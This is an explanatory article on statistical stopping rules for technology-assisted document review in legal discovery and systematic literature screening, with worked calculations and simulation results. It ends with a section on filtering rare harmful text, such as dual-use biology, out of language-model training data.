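1. Choose a recall target t and a confidence level, such as 80% and 95%.
2. Label random documents from the whole pool to obtain r positives.
3. Calculate j, the number of those positives that the review must reach.
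4. Run the review without letting the sample influence it, and stop when it reaches the jth sampled positive.

To find j, consider the moment when the review has reached a share t of all the positives. The rule stops too early only if at least j of the r sampled positives come before that moment. Each of them does so with probability t, so the chance of stopping too early is

P(at least j of r) = Σₖ₌ⱼʳ C(r, k) · tᵏ · (1 − t)ʳ⁻ᵏ

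where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from r. The rule uses the smallest j that makes this chance 5% or less.

With 14 sampled positives and a target of 80%, the review has to reach all 14 before stopping. The chance that all 14 come before the 80% point is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4.4%. With 13 it would be 5.5%, so 14 is the smallest number that keeps this chance below 5%. With 100 sampled positives, the review can stop at the 87th, where the chance of stopping too early is 4.7%. At the 86th it would be 8.0%.

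The lawyer can check progress after every batch because j is fixed before the review begins. At the 87th positive, the simple estimate of recall is 87%, but the lawyer can certify only that recall is at least 80%. A larger sample lets the review stop sooner with the same certified recall.

The formula treats the sampled positives as independent draws, although no document can enter the sample twice. For recall targets above 50%, this approximation can make the rule stricter than necessary but never too lax. The rule works no matter what order the documents are read in, so lawyers can add keyword searches or change software partway through.

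Cormack and Grossman had earlier proposed stopping once a review had found all 10 randomly sampled positives, which they said gave 70% recall with 95% confidence. Lewis and colleagues found no other earlier rule of this kind whose statistical guarantee held. They calculated that, at the same confidence level, 9 positives are enough to certify 70% recall and 10 are enough for 74%.

They also offer a rule that requires less reviewing but aims for the target recall without a confidence margin. With 10 sampled positives and an 80% target, reviewing stops once nine of them have been found. Expected recall is then 82%, with a 38% chance of falling below the target.

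### The cost of a larger sample and the cost of overshooting

The table applies the QBCB rule to a target of 80% recall at 95% confidence. Expected recall is j/(r + 1), by the same reasoning about gaps as before. The last two columns give the average number of random labels needed to obtain the sampled positives.

| Positives in sample | Stop at | Expected recall | Labels at 1% prevalence | Labels at 0.1% prevalence |
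|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14th | 93% | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| 21 | 21st | 95% | 2,100 | 21,000 |
| 22 | 21st | 91% | 2,200 | 22,000 |
| 30 | 28th | 90% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 45th | 88% | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 87th | 86% | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 457 | 380th | 83% | 45,700 | 457,000 |

Certifying recall takes more labels when positives are rare. In a pool of 100,000 documents with 100 positives, even the smallest sample would take about 14,000 labels, and a sample containing all 100 positives would mean labeling practically everything. Higher targets also take more labels. A 90% target needs at least 29 sampled positives (0.9²⁹ is about 0.047). *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) puts the number at 49 and notes that such a sample can be difficult to obtain.

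A slightly larger sample can be worse than a smaller one. With 21 positives, the review must still reach every one, so sampling and reading both take more work than with 14. With 22, the review can miss one. Each additional positive from 23 to 29 again increases the work of both sampling and reading, and with 30 the review can miss two.

At 1% prevalence, a sample with 100 positives instead of 14 requires about 8,600 more labels and lowers expected recall from 93% to 86%. The lower recall saves reading, because the last positives in a ranking tend to lie far apart. A company that must hand over 80% of its responsive documents also gets no benefit from giving its opponent 93%. The larger sample makes a very long review less likely, too. With 14 positives, there is a 13% chance that the last one lies in the final 1% of all positives, in which case reviewers may have to read most of the collection.

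Lewis and colleagues simulated the trade-off on a random fifth of a large collection of Reuters news stories. They chose nine subjects to cover three levels of prevalence and three of difficulty. For each subject they ran one review, starting with a single relevant story and taking the top-ranked stories 200 at a time until none remained. They then drew 100 random samples of each size and recorded where the rule would have stopped the review and how many labels the sample and review would have used in total.

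On a common but difficult subject, with a prevalence of about 3%, recall fell below 80% in only a few cases at any sample size. But with 14 sampled positives, the review ran for 759 batches in the worst case and used 152,324 labels, nearly enough to cover the whole collection of about 161,000 stories. The worst case needed the fewest labels with 129 sampled positives. On a subject of medium prevalence and difficulty, the worst case needed 14 times as many labels with 14 sampled positives as with 30.

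Stories about Algeria were an exception, in that the smallest sample required the fewest labels overall. These stories made up only 0.24% of the collection, so finding each positive by random sampling took about 411 labels. The review reached every relevant story within 6,400 documents, which limited the extra labeling that overshooting could cause.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that labeling a larger sample lowers the total cost in almost all scenarios. Their evidence is stronger for the worst cases than for typical ones, because they report a lower median cost for only two subjects, with prevalences of about 1% and 3%. The simulations also assume every label costs the same. A small sample would look better if a senior lawyer had to label it at a higher rate.

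*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) objects that rules of this type certify recall without considering the cost of reaching the target. It also criticizes existing stopping rules for counting relevant documents while ignoring how much information each contains.

### What the certificate assumes

The 95% applies to the random draw of the sample, so up to one review in twenty that follows the rule correctly will still fall short of its target. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If the lawyer wrongly marks an irrelevant document as positive in a sample of 14 positives, the review has to reach that document too, and the model may rank it near the bottom of the collection. In a sample of 100 positives, such a mistake uses up one of the 13 permitted misses. If the person labeling the sample doesn't recognize some kind of responsive document, the certificate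 doesn't cover that kind.

The rule also counts a document as found once a reviewer has opened it, even if the reviewer rejects it. If reviewers rejected 34% of the responsive documents they read, as they did in the opioid review, then at 80% recall under the rule they would hand over only about 53% of the responsive documents. Cormack and colleagues propose mixing blind assessments into the review to compare its recall with what a full manual review would have achieved.

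The sample must be drawn at random from the whole pool and must not affect the review. If the model trains on the sampled positives, it will find similar documents early, and the review will stop too soon. In the simulations, Lewis and colleagues assumed that separate staff labeled the sample. The pool must also stay fixed, since a sample drawn in January can't measure recall for emails added in March. Lewis and colleagues leave growing collections and reviewers who disagree to future work.

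Even when all these conditions hold, the review may miss a small group of documents completely. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the positives and the review finds none of it. A sample with 100 positives would contain about five from the group, well within the 13 permitted misses, so the review would usually pass. A sample with 14 positives would contain none from the group 49% of the time. If it contained any, the review could not stop until it found them.

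The larger sample can help the lawyer notice the problem. Its unreached positives already have labels, so the lawyer can read them after the review stops and see whether they have something in common. Certifying 80% recall for the group would take at least 14 sampled positives from it, or about 28,000 random labels at an overall prevalence of 1%.

### Auditing a fixed selection

A lawyer can use the QBCB rule to decide when to stop. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari instead start with a selection that is already fixed, such as the documents a classifier has chosen, and audit the items left out of it. They also prove how many labels any such audit needs.

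Suppose the selection excludes N₀ documents and the auditor wants to show that fewer than m of them are relevant. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari consider audits that wrongly give this assurance with probability at most δ, and that give it with probability at least 1 − β when nothing relevant is missing. Every such audit must label at least

(1 − β − δ) · N₀ / m

excluded documents on average when nothing is missing. The proof hides m relevant documents at random among the excluded ones. An audit that labels T of them overlooks all m with probability at least 1 − mT/N₀. It then sees exactly what it would have seen if nothing were missing, so it gives the same assurance, now wrongly.

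With 70,000 excluded documents, m = 700 and both error rates at 5%, the minimum is 90 labels. A simple random sample needs 299, provided all the sampled documents turn out to be irrelevant. A better way of choosing documents could therefore save at most about 70% of the labels. Auditing the selected documents as well would not lower the minimum.

To bound recall, an auditor needs to estimate how many relevant documents the selection found as well as how many it missed. In the paper's example, a rule selects 30,000 sentences from 100,000. An auditor labels 300 of the excluded sentences and finds none relevant, which implies that the rule missed at most 853. The auditor also labels 500 of the selected sentences and finds 100 relevant, which implies that the whole selection contains at least 4,983. Both bounds hold together with 95% confidence, so recall is at least 4,983 / (4,983 + 853), or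 85.3%, at that same confidence.

This result depends heavily on finding no relevant sentence among the 300. Finding one would raise the limit on missed sentences to 1,287 and lower the certified recall to 79%, and finding two would lower the recall to 75%. These figures come from calculations, not experiments, so they don't show how often real searches would pass.

A good search can easily fail certification when relevant documents are rare. Suppose a review has found 950 of the 1,000 relevant documents in a collection and excluded 70,000 documents. To certify 80% recall, an auditor would have to label about 876 randomly chosen excluded documents and find none relevant. The chance of that is only about 53%, even though the true recall is 95%.

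If the audit fails, the lawyer can use its labels to improve the search, but the next audit needs fresh labels. To keep the overall error rate at 5% over several rounds, the lawyer also has to decide in advance how to divide that 5% among the rounds.

A lawyer choosing among several nested selections can avoid dividing the 5% among the tests. The lawyer fixes the selections and the limit on missed documents beforehand, tests the selections from largest to smallest, stops at the first failure, and uses the smallest one that passed. Each test can use the full 5% because the procedure can approve a selection that exceeds the limit only if it passes the first such selection in the sequence.

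Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also describe separate audits for known groups, such as document types or time periods. A lawyer could use one to put an upper limit on how many relevant spreadsheets the search missed, but someone has to think of the group first. To account for labeling errors, they divide the upper limit on missed documents by the smallest share of relevant documents that the auditor can be trusted to recognize. If that share is 80%, a limit of 856 becomes about 1,070. The correction doesn't extend to the recall figure, because irrelevant documents marked as relevant would inflate the number found.

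### What courts have asked for

Lewis and colleagues argue that the lack of valid stopping rules has held back continuous review in some legal settings. A model agreement from the US Justice Department's antitrust division covers only reviews that finish training before the main reading begins. They add that courts have sanctioned parties for missing stated targets, citing a 2018 case about airline travel.

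The most detailed protocol is in the order by Gilbert (2018) in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a case about chicken prices. Grossman signed the order as special master. After a technology-assisted review, the company draws 500 random documents from those its reviewers marked responsive, 500 from those they marked non-responsive and 2,000 from those nobody read. A lawyer who knows the case labels all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. The company then scales up the counts to estimate recall, so its reviewers' mistakes lower the estimate.

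Suppose the three groups contain 50,000, 100,000 and 850,000 documents, and the lawyer finds 400, 10 and 10 responsive ones in the samples. The estimates are then 40,000 responsive documents found, 2,000 wrongly rejected and 4,250 never read, which gives a recall of 86%. Each responsive document in the last sample represents 425 in the group, so sampling error there alone could put recall between about 80% and 91%. The order requires only the point estimate.

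The order describes an estimate of around 70% to 80% as consistent with an adequate review, but doesn't treat the number as decisive. The company must also give its opponent the missed responsive documents found in the sample, unless they are privileged, so that both sides can judge whether they are new and important. If too many such documents remain, the review continues and the company may have to repeat the test. The order doesn't account for the bias that repeated tests can introduce.

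In the polyurethane case, the defendants proposed to estimate the number of responsive documents from a random sample and pause the review after finding 70% of that number. They would then sample the unread documents and resume if estimated recall was below 70%. Francis illustrates the first step with a sample of 2,400 documents, 72 of them responsive, from a collection of 100,000. The estimate is 3,000 responsive documents, so the review pauses after finding 2,100. Because of sampling error, true recall at that point could be from about 56% to 88%.

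Francis also objected to the defendants' plan to filter their documents by keyword first and measure recall only on what remained. Grossman, now the plaintiffs' expert, gave an example with 100,000 responsive documents. If the keywords keep 70,000 of them and the review finds 49,000, the company can report 70% recall, although it has found only 49%. Francis thought it unreasonable, too, to ignore the content of the last batches when CAL makes them easy to examine.

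But Francis did not recommend imposing the plaintiffs' rule about the last two batches, because a review might reasonably stop while it was still finding unimportant invoices. He also did not think the defendants had to count their reviewers' mistakes, which the chicken order does require. He suggested a court could allow for those mistakes by expecting a slightly higher figure, such as 72% or 75% instead of 70%. An adjustment of that size would have been far too small for the opioid review.

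## Screening medical literature and deciding when to stop

A systematic review gathers every study on a narrow question, such as how well a blood test detects an infection, and draws one conclusion from them. Researchers search databases broadly, read the title and abstract of every record, and then read the full text of those that might qualify. *TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) cites field data in which the median review had 2,928 records to screen. About 8% were read in full, and about 1%, or roughly 29 studies, entered the final analysis.

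One missed study can change a review's conclusion. Suppose a health service will adopt a test only if it detects more than 75% of cases. In each of nine small studies, the test detected 16 of 20 patients with the disease, or 80%. In a tenth study, it detected 210 of 300, or 70%. Across all ten studies, it detected 354 of 480, or 74%, so the service should reject it. A review that missed only the tenth study would have 90% recall and reach the opposite conclusion. Researchers who test screening tools therefore usually aim for at least 95% recall, whereas the order in the chicken case accepted 70% to 80%.

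### Ranking abstracts with active learning

ASReview, an open-source program from Utrecht University, applies the CAL loop to abstracts. The reviewer reads random records until they have found one relevant and one irrelevant record, then reads the rest in the order the model ranks them. *ASReview LAB v.2* (de Bruin, Lombaers and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that retrains the model in the background, so several people can label records at once without waiting.

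One simulation used a published review of how post-traumatic stress disorder develops over time, in which 38 of 4,455 papers were relevant. A reviewer would have found all 38 after reading an average of 542 papers with the old default model and 271, or 6% of the pool, with the new one. The developers tuned the new model on reviews from the same public collection, so it may save less reading on a new topic. With a heavier model that compares the meaning of texts, the reviewer would have read 267 papers, only four fewer, and the model took about 15 minutes on a laptop to process text that the default model handles in seconds.

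Savings differ greatly between reviews. In *When to stop reviewing*, Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026) ran the older version of ASReview 7,000 times on each of five published reviews. Each run began with a random sample of 1% to 30% of the records.

| Review | Records | Relevant | Read before the last relevant study, average (range) | Longest run of irrelevant records between finds, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
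| Small vessel disease and dementia | 4,878 | 10 | 2.9% (0.1–4.4%) | about 100 |
| Predicting software faults | 8,793 | 104 | 13% (2–22%) | about 840 |
| Treatment choices of older cancer patients | 1,970 | 33 | 38% (6–53%) | about 450 |
| Treatments for Wilson disease | 2,873 | 26 | 43% (4–60%) | about 900 |
| Emicizumab, a hemophilia drug | 975 | 74 | 77% (19–95%) | about 140 |

The percentages evidently exclude the random starting records, so they understate the real effort. A run that started with 30% of the pool could not otherwise have finished after screening only 4.4% of it.

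The last relevant papers often have abstracts that give the model little information. *Machine learning to optimize literature screening in medical guideline development* (2024) reports simulations for 14 clinical questions, in which the amount of reading fell by 13% to 98%. It attributes the differences to how clear the abstracts were, how specific the inclusion criteria were, and whether the abstracts contained the facts that made a study eligible. The results also depended on the quality of the labels. The usual measure, work saved over sampling, is the share of records still unread at 95% recall, minus the 5% that random reading would leave. Work saved averaged 50% with the clinicians' labels, 69% after a research methodologist had checked them, and 75% when only studies that passed full-text reading counted as relevant.

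A second model may find papers that the first ranks low. ASReview now lets a team switch models partway through screening, for instance from one based on word counts to one based on meaning after 100 irrelevant records in a row. De Bruin and colleagues expect switching to reduce the risk of missing whole classes of relevant papers, but the simulation of the trauma review tested each model separately.

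### Language models as screeners

A language model can judge every abstract against written criteria, as aiR did with the opioid documents. Kataoka and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash the criteria for five reviews about sepsis and told it to include a study when in doubt. Across 16,645 records, it missed four relevant studies, with recall of 94% to 100% on each review. It excluded 49% to 88% of each review's records. Precision was 2% to 15%, so people would still have to read 7 to 50 of the remaining records for each relevant one.

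Other results are less encouraging. Kataoka and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 15 language-model screeners that found a pooled recall of 81% (95% confidence interval 62% to 92%). At that recall, a review with 29 eligible studies would miss five or six. Newer models are not necessarily better. Gemini 3.0 Flash reached 96.1% recall on the data used to tune the settings, which were 1,993 records about animal studies of depression. None of nine other models from four developers exceeded this, and the most recent ones tended to have higher precision but lower recall. Kataoka and colleagues built the tool they tested, so other researchers need to confirm the sepsis results.

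De Bruin and colleagues argue that humans should keep the final decision because language models can produce false outputs. Someone still has to find out how many relevant studies a model excluded, which is the same problem as deciding when to stop reading a ranked list.

### Rules of thumb for stopping

*Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews of prognosis studies* (2025) reports that researchers have not agreed on a stopping rule and that most ready-made tools include none. The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row. ASReview now counts consecutive irrelevant records and suggests stopping or changing models when the count reaches a limit set by the user.

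Published reviews stop after quite short runs of irrelevant records. *Running Performance Decline in IRONMAN-Distance Triathlon* (2026) stopped screening after 50 irrelevant records in a row, with 237 of 896 labeled. *Comparative Efficacy of Interventions for Burnout in Physician Residents* (2026) set the limit at 25 records or 1% of the pool, whichever was larger, and also checked that its search had found the important trials from earlier reviews.

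As in legal reviews, a short run of irrelevant records is weak evidence that little remains. If 1% of the unread records are relevant, stopping misses 5 studies when 500 records are unread and 100 when 10,000 are. Kempny and colleagues describe a review of how people enter organized crime groups. The review team read 2,908 of 35,353 records and stopped after 100 irrelevant ones in a row. When the team later checked the reference lists of the included studies, it found more relevant records among those it had excluded unread.

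*The SAFE procedure* (2024) adds three conditions to the run of about 50. The team must have found all the key papers it already knew of, read at least 10% of the pool, and read at least twice as many records as it expects to be relevant. These conditions guard against stopping very early, but a team could meet all four in the Wilson disease review and still be hundreds of records from the next relevant study.

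Stopping after a fixed percentage of the records adapts even less to the individual review. In the five simulated reviews, the average percentage of records screened before the last relevant study was found ranged from 2.9% to 77%, so no single percentage would suit them all.

Cormack and Grossman's knee rule looks for a bend in the gain curve instead. Let Rel(s) be the number of relevant records among the first s. The bend i is the point on the curve farthest from a straight line between its start and its current end. The rule compares the slopes before and after the bend:

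ρ = [Rel(i) / i] ÷ [(Rel(s) − Rel(i) + 1) / (s − i)]

The review stops once s is at least 1,000 and ρ is at least 156 − Rel(s), or at least 6 if 150 or more relevant records have been found. Reviews that have found few relevant records therefore need a much sharper bend before they stop. Suppose one review finds 30 relevant studies in its first 300 records, another finds 150 in its first 1,500, and neither finds any more. Both stop at record 1,560, which is 1,260 records after the first review's last relevant study but only 60 after the second's.

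Cormack and Grossman's budget rule adds a minimum amount of reading. Reviewers stop when ρ has reached 6 and they have read at least 10 × C / Rel(s) records, where C is the size of the pool and Rel(s) is the number of relevant records found so far. This minimum is at least as many records as a random search would need to read, on average, to find 10 relevant ones. With 25 found in a pool of 5,000, the minimum is 2,000. Reviewers also stop once they have read 75% of the pool, regardless of the curve's shape.

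Yang and colleagues compared these rules in 450 simulated searches of news stories. They counted the documents read plus, when a rule stopped too soon, the extra documents the searcher would have needed to read to reach the target recall. For the 70% recall that Cormack and Grossman had in mind, this total was 2.4 times the minimum possible with the knee rule and 4.0 times with the budget rule. Neither rule can be set to a different recall target.

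### Testing the unread records at random

Some teams label a random sample at the start, use it to estimate how many relevant studies the pool contains, and stop after finding 95% of that number. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, calculated the outcomes for a pool of 20,000 records, 500 of them relevant, and a starting sample of 1,000. In 48% of cases, the estimate is too low and the review falls short of 95% recall. In another 29%, the estimate is so high that the team never reaches its target and reads every record. In Kempny and colleagues' simulations, stopping at the estimated total would have missed at least one study 58% of the time.

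Callaghan and Müller-Hansen take their random sample at the end instead, from the records that nobody has read.

1. Read records in ranked order until relevant ones become scarce.
2. Calculate K, the smallest number of relevant records that must still be unread if recall is below the target.
3. Read the unread records in random order.
4. After each one, calculate the probability of finding so few relevant records if K had been left at the start of step 3. Stop when it falls below 5%.

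Suppose a review has found 190 studies, 2,000 records are unread, and the target is 95% recall. If 10 relevant studies remained, recall would be 190/200, exactly 95%. Missing the target therefore means that at least 11 remain. If 11 do, the chance that a random sample of 476 contains none of them is

(1524/2000) × (1523/1999) × … × (1514/1990) = 0.0499

The chance that all 11 studies lie among the 1,524 records outside the sample is the product of 11 fractions, one for each study. A sample of 475 records gives a chance of 0.0502, so 476 is the smallest sample that, if it contains none of the studies, rejects the possibility that there are 11 at 95% confidence. This is called a hypergeometric test, after the distribution for draws without replacement.

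If the sample turns up one relevant study, the team must recalculate K, because recall has improved but the evidence that few relevant studies remain is weaker. K is now 12, and the team has to read about 676 random records in total without finding a second relevant study. Even a good review can easily face this extra work. If only five relevant studies remained, recall would already be 97%, but the chance of finding none of them in 476 records would be just 26%.

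The test requires much more screening when a review has few relevant studies. The next table shows the test applied to two of Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's data sets when recall reached 95%, and to a review of about the median size.

| Review | Found | Unread | Fewest remaining if the target is missed | Random records needed, with no find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 190 | 2,000 | 11 | 476 |
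| Proton beam therapy | 228 | 3,369 | 13 | 693 |
| Review of median size | 28 | 2,000 | 2 | 1,553 |
| Computer science review | 45 | 5,029 | 3 | 3,176 |

With 28 studies found, the team would have to read more than three-quarters of the remaining records. Lewis and colleagues' binomial certificate would be even harder to obtain, because certifying 95% recall takes a sample with at least 59 relevant studies (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049), which is more than a review of median size contains.

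Callaghan and Müller-Hansen simulated 21 published reviews, 100 times each, with a target of 95% recall.

| Stopping rule | Runs that missed the target | Average share of reading saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50 irrelevant records in a row | 39% | 41% |
| Estimate from a starting sample | 40% | most often none |
| Test on random records | 3.3% | 15% |
| Same test on ranked records | 1.0% | 17% |

The last row is a variant that needs no random reading because it treats the most recently screened records in the ranking as if they were a random sample of what was left. If top-ranked records are at least as likely to be relevant as the others, the variant will tend to read too much rather than too little. This assumption held well in these reviews, but it could fail in a search with tunnel vision. The variant can also read much more than necessary. When Yang and colleagues set a target of only 10%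 recall on news stories, it reached 76% on average before stopping.

The random version does not depend on the ranking, so a poor model saves the team less reading but does not raise the risk of stopping too soon. Repeated checking weakens the guarantee, as it does in legal reviews. If 12 studies remained in the worked example, a team could wrongly stop at 476 records with none found, or at about 676 with one found. The combined chance is about 6.8%, above the promised 5%. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen leave a formal correction to future work and consider the problem minor in practice, since their simulations stayed below 5%. A team can avoid it by fixing the sample size in advance and testing once.

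### Estimating what remains from the rate of finds

Random reading gives up the advantage of the ranking. Model-based rules estimate the number of missing studies from the ranked records themselves.

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen describe a rule by Howard and colleagues that uses the spacing of recent finds. Suppose the last two relevant studies in the worked example took 400 records to find, or one per 200. At that rate, the 2,000 unread records would contain 10 more, and recall so far would be 190/200, or 95%. Since the rate usually falls further down the ranking, the rule tends to underestimate recall. But it gives no margin of error, and the user must choose how many recent finds to count.

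Point-process rules, the subject of *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes*, fit a curve to the rate of finds over the whole ranking so far and extend it to the end. If λ(x) is the fitted rate at position x, the expected number of relevant records after position s in a pool of N is

∫ₛᴺ λ(x) dx

Suppose four successive batches of 250 records contain 80, 40, 20 and 10 relevant studies, 150 in all. If the number per batch keeps halving, about 10 more remain and recall is about 94%. If relevant studies also turn up independently of one another at the fitted rate (a Poisson process), there is a 95% chance that no more than 15 remain, so recall is at least about 91%.

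The curve may change shape beyond the last record read. If relevant studies with uninformative abstracts are scattered through the next 9,000 records at a rate of one per 250, 36 remain unfound and recall is only 81%. This would be hard to detect from the first 1,000 records.

Yang and colleagues estimate recall from the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of a fitted curve. They divide the sum of the probabilities for the records already read by the sum for the whole pool. A more cautious version stops only when the lower end of a 95% confidence interval reaches the target. For a target of 70%, this version took 2.4 times the minimum review effort, about the same as the knee rule. At 90%, it took 3.4 times the minimum, compared with 2.4 for the knee rule. Unlike the knee rule, it can be set to any recall target, and it took much less effort at targets of 50% and below.

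The estimate is accurate only if the classifier's probabilities are. On easy subjects, the classifier gave too many unread stories a fair chance of being relevant, so the simpler version stopped too late. On hard subjects, the classifier scored nearly everything as irrelevant, so screening stopped too soon. A medical team most needs a warning when a search is difficult and a few oddly worded studies are still unread.

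### Stopping when the conclusion is settled

All the rules so far count studies, but readers of a review mainly want to know whether its conclusion is right. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* (2019) recommended watching how much the combined result still changed as new studies came in. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) turns this idea into two rules for deciding whether a diagnostic test meets a set standard.

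The confidence boundary rule recalculates the combined result after each relevant study and stops the screening when the whole 95% confidence interval is above or below the standard. In the earlier example, the nine small studies give a combined estimate of 80%, with an interval of roughly 74% to 86%. The interval includes the 75% standard, so the reviewer keeps reading and may find the large tenth study.

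The other rule, harmonic shrinkage, does not take study size into account. It uses a margin around the standard that narrows with each study, and the reviewer stops when all the combined estimates so far are on the same side of the standard and outside the current margin. For a standard of 75%, the upper edge of the margin with Fletcher and Stevenson's settings is 81.25% after one study and 78.1% after two. In the example, both estimates would be 80%, so the reviewer would stop after two of the ten studies and adopt the test.

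Fletcher and Stevenson tested both rules on 135 questions from published reviews of diagnostic tests, with records ranked by the 2015 version of CAL. They asked whether each test's sensitivity (the share of cases it detects) was above 75%, and compared the answer at the stopping point with the answer from all the available studies.

| Stopping rule | Recall | Records left unread | Same answer as all the studies |
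|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic shrinkage | 18% | 93% | 81% |
| Confidence boundary | 42% | 74% | 93% |
| Knee rule, fixed threshold of 2 | 91% | 75% | 98% |
| S-CAL, earlier-stopping version | 98% | 60% | 100% |
| Knee rule, sliding threshold | 100% | 8% | 100% |

On this question, the knee rule with a fixed threshold left as many records unread as the confidence boundary and gave the right answer more often. The confidence boundary left more records unread when the question was about false alarms, specifically whether healthy people test positive less than 10% of the time. It left 85% of the records unread and matched the answer from the full set of records in 97% of cases, while the knee rule left 75% unread and matched it in 99%.

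The confidence boundary's low average recall combines two very different outcomes. On sensitivity, the rule never stopped for 22% of the questions, so the reviewer read everything. For the rest, judging by the averages, it stopped after about 5% of the records, with about a quarter of the relevant studies found. Fletcher and Stevenson call a stop appropriate if the full evidence is clear enough to settle the question, and reading to the end appropriate if it is not. By this standard, the confidence boundary made the appropriate choice for 80% of the questions and the knee rule for 59%.

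The 95% interval does not give a 95% guarantee here, because the rule checks it after every study. Fletcher and Stevenson describe both rules as heuristics and warn that they may perform poorly with few or small studies, which are common for rare diseases. A review also has to answer questions besides the one being monitored, such as whether the test works equally well in children.

### Weighing another study against the cost of reading

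*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, also by Fletcher and Stevenson, puts reading and mistakes on the same scale. Let b be the reviewer's current probability that the diagnostic test is good enough, and q the probability above which the reviewer would adopt it. Knowing the truth before deciding would be worth, on average,

V = min( b × (1 − q), (1 − b) × q )

with the gains and losses scaled to add up to 1. One more record cannot be worth more than this, and it is worth nothing unless it contains a usable study. If the chance of that is r and reading a record costs c, the reviewer continues while r × V > c.

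Suppose q is 0.5, b is 0.9 and one record in 40 contains a usable study. Then V is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the next record is worth up to 0.00125. If the effort of reading a record is valued at 0.0001, the reviewer continues. Once b reaches 0.995, the next record is worth at most about 0.00006, and the reviewer stops, even if many relevant studies remain unread.

Fletcher and Stevenson set up their methods on 67 of the 135 questions and tested them on the other 68. The next table shows results with q at 0.5 and a reading cost of 0.0001. The batch version of the rule values a block of upcoming records together, so one unpromising record cannot end the search. Net value is the average gain or loss from the decision, minus the cost of reading.

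| Stopping rule | Records read | Recall | Right decisions | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-theoretic, in batches | 621 | 39% | 88% | 0.129 |
| Always 100 records | 100 | 37% | 75% | 0.115 |
| Bend in the gain curve | 1,586 | 85% | 99% | 0.084 |
| Learned policy aiming for recall | 6,012 | 100% | 100% | −0.351 |

The ranking of the rules depends on how heavily a wrong decision is weighted against reading. This comparison treats a wrong decision as equivalent to reading 5,000 abstracts. Above about 9,400 abstracts, the bend rule's extra accuracy would outweigh its extra reading, though the decision-theoretic rule would then stop later too. A health service deciding on a test for many thousands of patients could easily weight a mistake more heavily than that. When the reviewer was willing to adopt a test on weak evidence (q = 0.2), always reading 100 records had a higher net value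 than the decision-theoretic rule.

The comparison also included Lewis and colleagues' certificate, but its target and confidence level were chosen to maximize net value, so its 25% recall doesn't show how well it certifies a high target. All the rules used fixed rankings from a keyword formula, so the results may not carry over to a CAL review, where the ranking improves as people read.

The rule suits patent searches better, because one earlier document describing the invention is enough to reject an application. Fletcher and Stevenson tested it on 1,000 applications, half of which should have been rejected. The simplest version stopped after an average of 3.4 documents when they used a higher reading penalty of 0.001 and required strong evidence for rejection. It found only 8% of the relevant documents but led to the right decision 89% of the time.

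### What each rule lets a team promise

The tests used different reviews and targets, so their savings cannot be ranked against each other. The stopping rules also support different claims in the published review.

| Stopping rule | What has to hold | What the team can state |
|---|---|---|
| Run of irrelevant records, knee or budget | The ranking behaves as it did in earlier reviews | When and why it stopped |
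| Rate of finds, or predicted probabilities | The fitted curve or the probabilities hold for unread records | An estimate of recall |
| Test on random unread records | The draw is random, the labels are right and the team tests once | A minimum recall at a set confidence |
| Confidence boundary | Unread studies broadly agree with those read | That its answer to one question is probably settled |
| Decision-theoretic rule | The probabilities and stated costs are right | That more reading was not worth its cost |

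For a review meant to include all the evidence, the random test is the only one of these methods that supports a claim about recall without relying on the model. It is most efficient in large reviews with many relevant studies. With fewer than about 1,000 records, Kempny and colleagues see little benefit in stopping early. The confidence boundary and the decision-theoretic rule suit quicker tasks, such as deciding whether a cheap medical test is accurate enough for a first check, where the team can openly report that it left relevant studies unread.

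No stopping rule accounts for studies that the original database search missed. Kempny and colleagues recommend checking reference lists and asking specialists as well, which can reveal both these studies and those ranked near the bottom. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* advises teams to state the acceptable error in the review's protocol and to monitor several criteria at once, including whether they have found every subgroup they need.

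## Finding rare harmful text in training data

Language models learn mostly from text collected from the web, and a very small part of it could help someone build a weapon. Some developers look for such passages to remove them, so the model never learns what they contain. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, explain that making a model forget dangerous knowledge after training is difficult and can damage its other abilities. Other developers want examples of harmful text to train a classifier, which can then check a whole corpus, users' prompts or a model's answers.

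Removing harmful documents from training data requires finding nearly all of them. Suppose a corpus has 300 million documents and one in 10,000 is harmful. Removing 95% of the 30,000 harmful documents still leaves 1,500 for the model to learn from. Training a classifier, by contrast, may take only a few hundred harmful examples if they cover every kind of harm that matters. A classifier can miss kinds absent from its examples, as happened in Silcock and Löwe's hate speech tests. In practice, removal also depends on a classifier, because nobody can read 300 million documents.

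### Removing too much in order to miss little

Developers already filter out some kinds of harmful text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data before training but leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that can serve both medicine and biological weapons. A language model drew up a list of technical terms from 15,231 papers chosen by experts. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main corpus, stayed in. A strict filter removed all the others. A milder filter instead passed them to a classifier and removed those scoring above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the text for the last phase of training, this threshold removed 5.0% of the documents, compared with 2.0% for a threshold of 0.5.

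The strict filter had low precision. When the same language model classified about 75,000 documents that contained enough of the listed terms, it labeled only 11% as relevant, so the filter probably removed about eight harmless documents for every relevant one. Filtering lowered the trained model's average score on general tests only slightly, from 56.1% to 55.5%, but lowered its average on dual-use biology from 39.7% to 29.9%.

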